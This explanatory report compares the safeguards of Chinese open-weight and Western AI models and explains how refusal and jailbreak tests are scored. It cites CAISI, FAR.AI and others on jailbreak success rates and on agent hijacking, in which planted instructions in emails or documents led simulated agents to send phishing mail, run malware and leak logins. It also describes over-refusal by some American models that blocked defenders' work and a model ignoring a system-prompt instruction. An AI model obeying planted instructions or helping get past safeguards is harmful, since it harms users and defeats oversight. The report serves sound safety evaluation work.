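# Safety behaviour of Chinese open-weight and Western AI models, and the effect of system-prompt language on guardrails

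## What the safeguards are and which models are being compared

Large language models are programs that produce text and computer code in response to written requests, and they can increasingly operate other software. Some users ask for harmful things, such as a working computer virus, instructions for making a nerve agent, or a convincing fraud letter. Developers therefore train their models to decline certain requests, and the companies that run the models for the public add their own checks. Anything that stops a model from giving harmful help is a safeguard, or guardrail.

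Comparisons of "Chinese" and "Western" safeguards can easily confuse three separate facts: where the developer is based, whether anyone can download the model, and which safeguards were running during the test. A Chinese model is one whose developer is based in China, and a Western model is one whose developer is based in the United States or Europe. The developer's location doesn't determine whether a model can be downloaded or which safeguards were running when it was tested. An American cloud company can host a Chinese model. Alibaba has released hundreds of models for free download but kept Qwen3-Max on its own servers, and OpenAI has released several downloadable models, although it is best known for models that outsiders can't download.

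### The route of one request

Suppose a travel company puts a chat assistant on its website, using a model that another firm hosts. A visitor asks the assistant for a program that steals the passwords saved in a browser.

The hosting company may first check the request with a provider filter, often a small, fast classifier that detects a few kinds of dangerous content. If the filter flags the request, the model never receives it, and the visitor gets an error or a stock reply.

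If the filter doesn't block the request, the model receives it along with the system prompt, which contains the travel company's standing instructions. These might limit the assistant to bookings and forbid it to write code. A system prompt is a weaker barrier than a filter because it is just more text for the model to read, and it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

The next safeguard is trained refusal, the model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. During training, the developer rewards these refusals, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. This makes "I can't help with that" the likely response to a request for a password stealer, without a separate component inspecting the request. Because refusal is likely but not certain, the same request sent twenty times may get nineteen refusals and one answer. A jailbreak,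 a prompt written to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give, works by making refusal less likely.

A guard model may also be watching. This is a separate model that judges requests, answers or actions against a written policy, and either the host or the travel company can run it. It can sit in front of the main model or behind it. Where the assistant can act, by sending an email or running code, the guard model can sit between the decision and the act. Finally the host may filter the answer on its way out and cut it off partway through. (A host can also suspend the accounts of people who keep trying, and in China state content rules shape what hosts filter.)

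All of this assumes that somebody else is running the model. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe open-weight models as those whose weights are free to download, use and modify, so that anyone can run them outside the developer's own app or programming interface. Closed models are available only through interfaces that the developer controls. Once the weights are on another computer, the safeguards fare differently:

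| Safeguard | Who controls it on a hosted service | On someone else's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Provider filter on the request | The host | Gone |
| System prompt | Whoever deploys the model | The new operator writes one, or leaves it out |
| Trained refusal | The developer, through training | Arrives with the weights, which the operator can alter |
| Guard model | The host or the deployer | Present only if the new operator installs one |
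| Provider filter on the answer | The host | Gone |

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* correctly states that no lab can enforce a guardrail once a model has been downloaded. The downloaded model still has its trained refusal behaviour, and a careful operator can rebuild the other safeguards. But an operator can also leave those out and edit the weights to remove the trained refusal.

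A third case falls between these two, in which a cloud company downloads a model and sells access to it. The company may or may not add its own filters, so "DeepSeek" can behave differently depending on which host sells it. A model can also change category within weeks. Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own interface on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It released them on 4 November. Until then, every user had to go through servers where Moonshot could apply filters, but afterwards they did not have to.

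A good test description therefore includes the set-up. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main AI testing body, measured the abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it ran the weights on rented cloud processors with the developer's recommended system prompt (CAISI, 2026). A refusal test in that set-up would measure the combined effect of the model's refusal training and the system prompt. It would leave out any filter on DeepSeek's own service, so a user of DeepSeek's app might get a different answer.

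### What the model reads

A model receives more text than the chat window shows. Before each reply, software joins several pieces of text into one sequence, with special markers to show where each piece starts and who supplied it. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by descriptions of any tools the model has, including each tool's name, what it does and what information it needs. The earlier turns of the conversation and the user's new message come next. The sequence also includes any text the assistant has retrieved by searching the web, opening a document or reading an email.

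The markers are only labels. Training teaches the model to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages and to treat a retrieved web page as information rather than instructions, but nothing in the model guarantees that it will. This makes agent hijacking possible, in which an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) obeys an instruction that an attacker has planted in the data it reads.

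The pieces can be, and often are, in different languages. For example, a Nigerian bank might buy an assistant from an American supplier. The supplier's system prompt and tool descriptions are in English, the customer writes in Igbo, and the document the assistant looks up may be in English or Hausa. If there is a guard model, it has its own prompt, with a policy that may be in English while the answer it reviews is in Igbo.

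"Tested in Igbo" can mean several things. The testers may have translated only the harmful request, or they may also have translated the system prompt (a localised system prompt) or the guard model's policy. These changes affect different safeguards. Translating the request tests the model's trained refusal in a language for which the developer may have provided few examples, particularly if it is a lower-resource language, one with little text available for training. Translating the system prompt changes the language of the instructions and leaves the request as it was. Some open-weight models also come with a template that inserts a default system prompt when the operator writes none, so a test "without a system prompt" may have had one.

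### The models and their users

Five Chinese model families recur in these comparisons: Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi, Z.ai's (formerly Zhipu's) GLM, and DeepSeek and MiniMax, which share their developers' names. DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou. All five developers have released major models as open weights. The closed Western models are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, though xAI has published the weights of some older versions.

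The third group is Western open-weight models, which matter most for a fair comparison because they have open weights like the Chinese models but differ in origin. They include OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama, the models of the French company Mistral, and Apertus, which Swiss public universities built and released along with its training data. Running Qwen and Gemma on the same machine keeps openness and filters the same while the country differs, whereas all three differ when DeepSeek's downloaded weights are compared with Claude on Anthropic's servers.

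The label "Western" has also become imprecise. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters (another word for weights) that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. It draws on a survey by Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Some of those adaptations involved further training, while others only changed the file format or fitted the model to particular chips. Changing the format leaves the Chinese developer's refusal training more or less as it was.

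The Chinese models' share of use depends heavily on whether one counts tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, or requests. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models through one interface, handled 235 trillion tokens in the week to 6 December 2026. *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (Liu 刘, 2026) reports that the seven Chinese models in the top ten accounted for 57.6% of these tokens and the three American ones for 9%. By number of requests, the four leading US developers are slightly ahead of the four leading Chinese ones, 46.9% to 43.9%. Long coding and agent jobs use far more tokens per request, which is one reason the two counts can differ. OpenRouter's figures also cover only its own traffic. They exclude developers' own interfaces, cloud platforms, private installations and consumer apps, as Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on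 OpenRouter* (2026) points out, so neither share measures the world market. The change over time is harder to explain by these limitations. A year earlier, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in OpenRouter's top nine.

Qwen also leads in downloads, with about 2.045 billion from January to July 2026, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta, according to Hugging Face figures in eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google* (2026). Developers have built 151,448 models on Qwen, 4.7 times as many as on Llama, according to Hugging Face figures that Constellation Research (2026) quotes. Each of these models may keep, weaken or add to the original's refusals.

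Download counts don't show how many people use a model, though, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly and each download is counted. Most downloads are also of models that are tiny by current standards. According to Wallstreetcn, models under 1 billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and models over 100 billion account for 1%. Kimi K3, by contrast, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). Anyone may download it, but hardly anyone owns a machine that could run it. Most users of the largest open-weight models therefore still rent them from a host, which can add its own filters.

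Estimates put the best Chinese models about three to ten months behind the best closed models in general ability. The low estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined benchmark index. By this measure, on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

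The gap is longer on tests that developers cannot prepare for. V4 Pro looked about two months behind American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tasks. *How far behind are open models?* similarly found, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. In computer security, where much of the worry about misuse lies, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, had measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older Chinese models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. For the tasks that matter here, the lag is therefore probably closer to six months than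 three. All these tests measure what a model can do, and a different kind of test is needed to find out whether it will do it for a criminal.

### How testers score refusal

Testers usually start with a list of harmful requests, often a few hundred, sorted by subject. They send each one to the model and save the reply. Human graders are slow and expensive, so the judge that grades the replies is usually another language model with written instructions, and careful testers check a sample of its grades by hand. The model's compliance rate is the share of harmful requests it answers.

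It can be hard to decide whether a reply counts as an answer, because many replies give a warning, refuse the worst part of the request, and then provide two paragraphs of useful detail. Suppose two models, A and B, receive the same 100 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean refusals | 60 | 70 |
| Partial answers with some harmful content | 25 | 5 |
| Full answers | 15 | 25 |
| Compliance rate, "any harmful content" | 40% | 30% |
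| Compliance rate, "fully compliant" | 15% | 25% |

From the same replies, Model A's rate is 40% under the strict rule and 15% under the lenient one. The ranking also changes, with A the more dangerous model under the strict rule and the safer one under the lenient rule. Both rules are defensible. The strict rule suits subjects where one detail is enough to do damage, and the lenient rule suits tasks where half an answer is useless. Comparing rates from different studies makes no sense without checking which rule each study used.

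Some replies fit no category. For example, a small model asked a question in Swahili may give a muddled answer that neither refuses nor helps. Scoring that answer as "not harmful" makes the model appear safe because its Swahili is poor. The judge may also read Swahili poorly, which makes its mistakes hard to separate from the model's.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a jailbreak or a hijacking works, and it depends heavily on how many tries the testers allow. If a jailbreak works one time in ten and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, so both 10% and 65% accurately describe the same model. The rate also depends on whether testers attack every request on the list or only those that the model refused when they asked plainly. For hijacking, testers often don't need a judge, since they can check whether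 the agent sent the money or deleted the file.

Small samples also add noise. With 100 requests, a measured compliance rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 22%, so a gap of three or four points between two models may be due to chance. A very low rate isn't necessarily good either, because a model that refused every request would score zero. To rule that out, testers also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses legitimate requests, such as a nurse's question about overdoses.

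## How often chat models refuse harmful requests

The simplest way to test a safeguard is to send a model one harmful question and read the reply. Because the test has no tools, documents or second turn, the result depends mostly on how the tester words the request, which safeguards are running and how strictly the judge grades. These factors matter a great deal, even in comparisons where the gap between models looks largest.

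### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when they were sent with a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the "U.S. reference models", according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a public summary by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI, which is part of NIST, published the evaluation on 30 September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It was the first full comparison of DeepSeek with the leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*.

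Both figures are attack success rates. NIST's summary gives no rate for the same requests without the jailbreak, so the 94% doesn't measure how R1-0528 responds to direct requests. NIST also described R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so V3.1, a later and more capable release, did no better.

The 94% is for one model, R1-0528, but NIST didn't specify which of the four American models in the evaluation went into the 8%. This matters because only one of the four, gpt-oss, has open weights. If the 8% is a plain average over all four, their rates add up to 32%, so gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests and would be far harder to jailbreak than R1-0528. If CAISI left gpt-oss out of the average, the comparison is between an open-weight Chinese model and closed American ones, and the difference could come from filters on the American side as well as from training.

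*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges instead of single figures: 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. If the American range covers all four models, gpt-oss did about as well as the closed ones. Ticong also writes that CAISI ran all the models from local weights, which can't be right for GPT-5 and Opus 4, since neither has downloadable weights.

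The announcement was openly political. Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, described the work as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate advanced Chinese models. Axios reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the findings would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

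None of this makes the 94% figure wrong, but the choice of reference models affects the 8% figure. Hansen, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, pointed out that xAI's Grok was not among the four. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers whose models CAISI used as references, have since resisted jailbreaks best in other tests, while a later version of Grok did badly.

Hartford, who makes the "uncensored" Dolphin models and so has a stake in the argument, attacked the evaluation more broadly in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. Hartford objected that CAISI used private benchmarks, which outsiders can't reproduce. That's true, but there is a good reason to keep benchmarks private, because public test questions can end up in a model's training data. Hartford also objected that CAISI left out Llama, Mistral and older American models, and argued that open models generally have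 fewer safety layers than proprietary ones.

Hartford overlooks gpt-oss when complaining about missing open models, but elsewhere in the same essay calls it "hilariously easy to jailbreak", without giving figures. Hartford accepts CAISI's main finding, that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-trained American ones, and attributes it to DeepSeek's smaller spending on safety training. The disagreement is therefore about the cause of the gap, which a test with only one Western open-weight model could not settle.

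### CAISI's test of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released a month earlier, and called the results on safeguards and security "mixed". This time the announcement included no statement from a cabinet secretary.

The cyber part of the refusal test used 30 single-message requests. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), they covered planning attacks, developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and payloads, sabotage, and evading common defences. Security professionals do many of the same things for legitimate reasons, so CAISI gave each request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose.

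CAISI first sent each request unmodified. It then tried 30 publicly available jailbreaks and reported the result for the one that worked best on each model. A language model judged the replies. Only "fully compliant" replies counted, which is the more lenient of the two scoring rules described earlier.

GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 requests under both conditions. Each request accounts for 3.3 percentage points, so a model that answers three has a measured compliance rate of 10%, but its true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Thirty requests are enough to distinguish a model that usually refuses from one that usually complies, but not to rank two models that both usually refuse.

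Choosing the best of 30 jailbreaks tends to raise the measured success rate. If each jailbreak really works 10% of the time, some will do better than that by luck on any set of 30 requests. The best will usually score 20% or more if the tester selects and scores it on the same requests. This error makes a model look less safe than it is, so GLM-5.2's rate is more convincing because it was low despite the selection.

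CAISI also measured how much useful detail the replies contained. It scored each reply by the percentage of relevant keywords it included from a rubric for that request. The best jailbreak tended to lower GLM-5.2's score, so a user who got past a refusal this way often received a vaguer answer than the model gave to the plain request.

CAISI doesn't explain why this happens. Possibly a jailbreak surrounds the request with so much other text that the model responds to that text instead of the request. An attack success rate alone would have missed this, because a judge can mark a reply as compliant even when it contains little that an attacker could use. The keyword measure can also mislead, because a wrong answer can contain all the right keywords.

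The biology results were worse for GLM-5.2. CAISI used a separate private set of sensitive biological questions and again recorded whether the models complied and how detailed their answers were, but didn't check the answers for accuracy. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of these questions than the other Chinese models, but it answered far more than the American models did, and in greater detail. Public jailbreaks had only a moderate effect, and here too they often made the answers less detailed.

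CAISI gave the cyber requests a stated malicious purpose but described the biology questions only as "sensitive", and a biologist might have an innocent reason to ask some of them. The American models' lower answer rate could reflect some over-refusal, which CAISI didn't measure, as well as better protection against weapons work. Nobody checked the answers for accuracy, so GLM-5.2's higher rate shows that it is more willing to answer, but not how much its answers would help an attacker.

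CAISI also tested the two groups with different safeguards. It reached the American models, GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus, through cloud services with the filters that ordinary customers get. It ran GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 from downloaded weights on its own servers, with no filter added, and warned that Z.ai's own service might give different results. Some of the biology gap may come from the American filters. All the American models were closed, so the test can't show how a Western open-weight model would have done under the same conditions.

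The three Chinese models are much easier to compare with each other, because all had open weights, ran on the same agency's servers and had no filters. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other two, and GLM-5.2 also answered fewer biology questions. That leaves differences in how the developers built and trained the models to explain these results.

The good cyber result also depends on how the requests are worded. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI asked it to develop exploits as an agent without an openly malicious purpose, and UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards allowed the same kind of work. The Next Web reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber benchmark. GLM-5.2 seems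 to have learned to recognise requests that state a bad intention, so a criminal may be able to avoid a refusal by not stating one.

### Plain requests and requests under attack

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, found an even wider gap between how a model responds to direct requests and how it responds to attacks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, but 98% to 100% of jailbreak attempts succeeded in each of these areas. The least demanding of the three attacks took about 15 minutes of work. It was a jailbreak written for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and posted on social media, and it worked on the new model unchanged.

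Struppek and colleagues ran these attacks through DeepSeek's own API, so DeepSeek could have filtered requests and answers. Any filter it used didn't stop the attacks. The lack of a host's protection complicates CAISI's comparison, but it can't explain this result.

The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. With GLM-5.2, by contrast, CAISI found that answers were often less detailed when an attack got past the refusal. The two findings concern different models and attacks, so both can be true. An attacker who can choose among many jailbreaks will presumably use the ones that preserve the model's abilities.

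Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much newer model, showed the same pattern in November 2026. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests and with as many as 99.4% under attack. The attack used the same short text for every request.

Anthropic's researchers have published similar results for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that CAISI tested. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and tested its own models alongside Z.ai's, so its results deserve more caution than those of a disinterested tester. Still, the figures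 for the Chinese model are in line with what FAR.AI found for two others.

These results seem harder to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 withstood public jailbreaks fairly well. Z.ai may have weakened the model's safeguards between the two versions, but the tests also differed. CAISI used a fixed collection of public jailbreaks on openly malicious questions, while Fasano and colleagues used simulations of cyber misuse. A model can do well against one collection of attacks and badly against another. A high attack success rate is therefore more informative than a low one, because a single working method is enough for misuse, while a low rate shows only that the attacks the testers tried mostly failed.

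Western models vary just as much. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four of them under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300, according to FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The Next Web adds that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Grok and Gemini, each of which works on many different requests.

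All four are closed models from American companies. FAR.AI measured the dollar cost of attacks on these models but success rates for the Chinese models, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly. But almost anybody could carry out an attack that costs less than $300 or one that takes 15 minutes. On this evidence, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were closer to DeepSeek-V4-Pro than to Claude Fable 5 in how well they resisted attacks.

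Newer Western models still differ, but by smaller amounts. The security company Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt, over one or several turns, gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* estimated that chance for chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, it estimated 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon.

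At those rates, twenty independent attempts at the chemical test would have about a 25% chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra and about a 69% chance against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since some attackers are better than others and a host can suspend an account after the first few tries. Even so, a fourfold difference per attempt between two American models is large enough to matter to anyone choosing between them.

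### Chinese models compared with one another

Holistic AI, a San Francisco company that sells tools for managing AI risks, ran one of the few tests that compare models from several Chinese developers. It sent each model about 300 prompts, including harmful, unethical, policy-sensitive and neutral ones. Kerravala (2025), in *The Chinese AI Surge*, reports two scores from the test. The safe-response rate is the share of replies to harmful or borderline prompts that were safe, and jailbreak resistance is the share of attacks that failed. Higher is better on both, unlike on a compliance rate.

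| Model | Safe-response rate | Jailbreak resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Above 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | Above 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | Above 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ-32B (Qwen) | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | 81% | 42% |

MiniMax M2 resisted 100% of jailbreaks, matching Claude and slightly exceeding GPT-4.5, while Kimi K2 resisted only 42%. That difference is too large to be due to chance. Alibaba's two Qwen models also had very different scores. This could reflect progress at Alibaba, since QwQ-32B is the older model, or the fact that only QwQ-32B reasons at length before it answers.

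The test has serious weaknesses. Holistic AI sells a product for making open models safer, and Kerravala's article ends by recommending it. The table also doesn't identify the exact Claude model, since "Claude 4.5" is a family. The attacks seem to have been mild. DeepSeek V3.2 Exp resisted 87% of them, weeks after CAISI had found that another DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. The models differ, but a stronger attack by CAISI more likely explains most of the gap. MiniMax M2 resisted all of Holistic AI's attacks, but it might have scored very differently against FAR.AI's.

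A safe-response rate also takes no account of over-refusal. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a new safety index on 1 December, uses a better design. The index combines four public evaluations with the company's own test of whether refusals survive common attacks, and it gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones. For the spread among Chinese models, CAISI's ranking of GLM-5.2 against DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 is firmer evidence than Holistic AI's table, because CAISI has no product to sell to the users of these models and documented its set-up. (It does have a government's interest in the outcome, though in this case the outcome favoured a Chinese model over its compatriots.)

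### National origin and model generation

Chinese developers started later and trail Western ones in ability by some months. Their safeguards may trail by about the same amount, in which case a fair comparison would set each Chinese model against a slightly older Western one.

The latest large Chinese models now usually refuse plainly malicious questions, much as Western ones do. Kimi K2 gave unsafe replies to about a fifth of Holistic AI's harmful and borderline prompts in 2025, and a year later Kimi K3.1 Pro answered only 0.3% of FAR.AI's direct requests. The prompts were different, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also refused every direct request in FAR.AI's test, and GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's cyber requests. Sensitive biology questions are the exception in these results.

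Resistance to attack hasn't improved in the same way. In CAISI's 2025 test, DeepSeek's later V3.1 was no harder to jailbreak than R1-0528, and FAR.AI jailbroke V4-Pro with a method carried over from V3.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed to resist attack more than three months after Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had succeeded, so a three-month lag does little to explain its failure.

The biology result for GLM-5.2 supports the same conclusion. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 answered many more of the sensitive questions than the American models did. Those models included Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026 and had about the same cyber ability as GLM-5.2, so at least one of them was of roughly the same generation. The difference in age therefore can't explain much of the gap, though the difference in filters could explain some of it.

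Knowing which country a model comes from helps somewhat in predicting whether it will hold up under attack, but knowing the developer helps much more. No Chinese model in FAR.AI's or Anthropic's tests held up. Two of the four American models in FAR.AI's July test did, and the other two broke for under $300. Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent closed models have resisted attacks well in several tests, by testers with different interests, but Google's and xAI's did not in July 2026. Among the Chinese developers, Z.ai did better than DeepSeek and Moonshot in CAISI's test, and MiniMax did best in Holistic AI's. Differences of that size within each country suggest that much depends on how much effort a company puts into safeguards and where it directs that effort.

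Openness is harder to rule out as a cause because every Chinese model in these tests has open weights and nearly every Western one is closed. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models also came out worst as agents in a tracker that appeared in December 2026. A developer that releases its weights may see less point in building strong refusals, since anyone can remove them, and it can't rely on a filter to catch what the model lets through. These incentives would be the same for Western and Chinese developers.

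The DeepSeek-V4-Pro result shows that missing filters are not the whole explanation, because FAR.AI attacked that model on DeepSeek's own service. The best remaining evidence is gpt-oss, an open-weight model that an American company released in 2025. If CAISI included it in the 8%, it resisted a common jailbreak far better than DeepSeek's model did, and open weights don't have to mean weak refusals. If Hartford is right that gpt-oss breaks easily, openness looks like a better explanation than nationality. Attacking gpt-oss and GLM with the same jailbreaks and no filters would help considerably in deciding between the two explanations.

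## Refusal and hijacking when models work as agents

A chat test ends after one reply, but an agent may send hundreds of messages during one job as it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to try next. A model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to what it will do as an agent. People other than the user can also slip instructions into the material the agent reads, a danger that a chat model without tools mostly avoids.

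### Long tasks with no stated purpose

GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's malicious cyber questions, each of which stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. Real attackers seldom state such a purpose. Suppose a browser maker has just published a patch for a security flaw, and someone gives an agent the patch and the old version of the browser and asks for the most powerful exploit it can build. A criminal might want this to attack people who haven't updated yet, while a security team might want it to find out how urgent the update is, and both can word the request identically. The agent then mostly reads error messages and crash reports, which look the same whoever made the request. If the model learned to refuse by recognising bad intentions, nothing in this job will trigger a refusal.

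CAISI tested this with ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The tasks use recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Each model could send up to 300 messages per task, and CAISI counted how many it completed before it refused or a filter blocked it. The score is the average over the ten tasks, so a low score means the safeguards stopped the work early. GLM-5.2 did not refuse in any of the tasks.

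GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks, which is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 31% per task. But the model could have refused at any message. If every task ran to its full length, it sent 3,000 messages without refusing, and even a 0.1% chance of refusal per message would have produced at least one refusal about 95% of the time. All ten tasks involved the same piece of software, so the result is less informative about other kinds of attack.

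CAISI's written findings don't give the American models' scores on this measure, but its capability tests indicate that trained refusal didn't stop those models from doing much of this work either. CAISI tested how well Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could build exploits with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off, because those safeguards would have caused refusals. The models kept their trained refusal yet earned between 38% and 57% of the available points on ExploitBench. Their safety advantage over GLM-5.2 here probably comes largely from filters, which can check the code an agent is writing even when no motive is stated. A Western open-weight model running without filters might be no safer than GLM-5.2.

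Other tests suggest that the result isn't peculiar to GLM-5.2 or to browser flaws. In July 2026 the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench and on an attack against a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. An order to break into a network sounds more hostile than a request to study a browser flaw, although companies do hire people to break into their own networks. The American models in this test also had their filters off, so the test doesn't show whether the public versions would have refused.

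Z.ai said it had added safeguards to GLM-5.3 to reject malicious requests and planned to restrict the most sensitive exploit features to vetted security partners at first, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Irregular, an AI security research firm, later tested the model on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of them at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because safeguards against malicious requests may not block a technical task with no stated motive, and a company can restrict features only on servers it controls.

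Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being explicitly told not to. This matters to anyone who plans to use a system prompt to limit what an agent does, even though the behaviour has nothing to do with crime.

Stricter safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face needed to analyse data from a hack by a rogue agent built with OpenAI technology. Leading American models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI model used to stop rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). This over-refusal came when it could do real damage. GLM-5.2 does the technical work regardless of who is asking, which made it useful to Hugging Face but could also make it useful to an attacker.

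### How a hijacking test works

In agent hijacking, unlike the tasks above, the user is honest and asks for something harmless.

In its earlier hijacking tests, CAISI used AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI used its own private test, HijackEval, which simulates a workspace. The agent has tools for handling invented emails, calendar entries and documents, and gets a task such as summarising the morning's mail. CAISI plants an attacker's instruction in one of the items and, when the agent finishes, checks whether it carried out the attacker's task partly or completely.

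The version for GLM-5.2 had four attacker tasks and three hiding places (email, calendar and documents), giving twelve combinations. CAISI used one set of scenarios to find the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks for each model and combination, then measured that attack's success on a different set. Using separate sets keeps the selection from inflating the score.

In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow the planted instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on their users' login details, all inside the simulation. NIST's summary gives only the 12-fold ratio, which could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%. The ratio shows a large difference between the models, but a company can't use it to work out how often its own agent would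 obey an attacker.

GLM-5.2 did much better, and none of the 31 public attacks ever hijacked it. But a developer can train a model to resist public attacks, so CAISI also used automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for attacks suited to a particular model. After each new candidate attack, CAISI recorded how often the best one found so far succeeded. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models in the test, but fewer than the closed American ones. The search was run five times and covered only one attacker task and one place to hide the attack, so the ranking could change in other scenarios.

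CAISI called GLM-5.2 "probably more robust" against hijacking than other open-weight models, but the only others it tested were DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, which are also Chinese. It again tested the American models with their filters on and the Chinese models without any. The results therefore show clear progress among Chinese models, but not whether a Western open-weight model would have resisted hijacking better.

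### Chinese and Western open-weight agents under the same attacks

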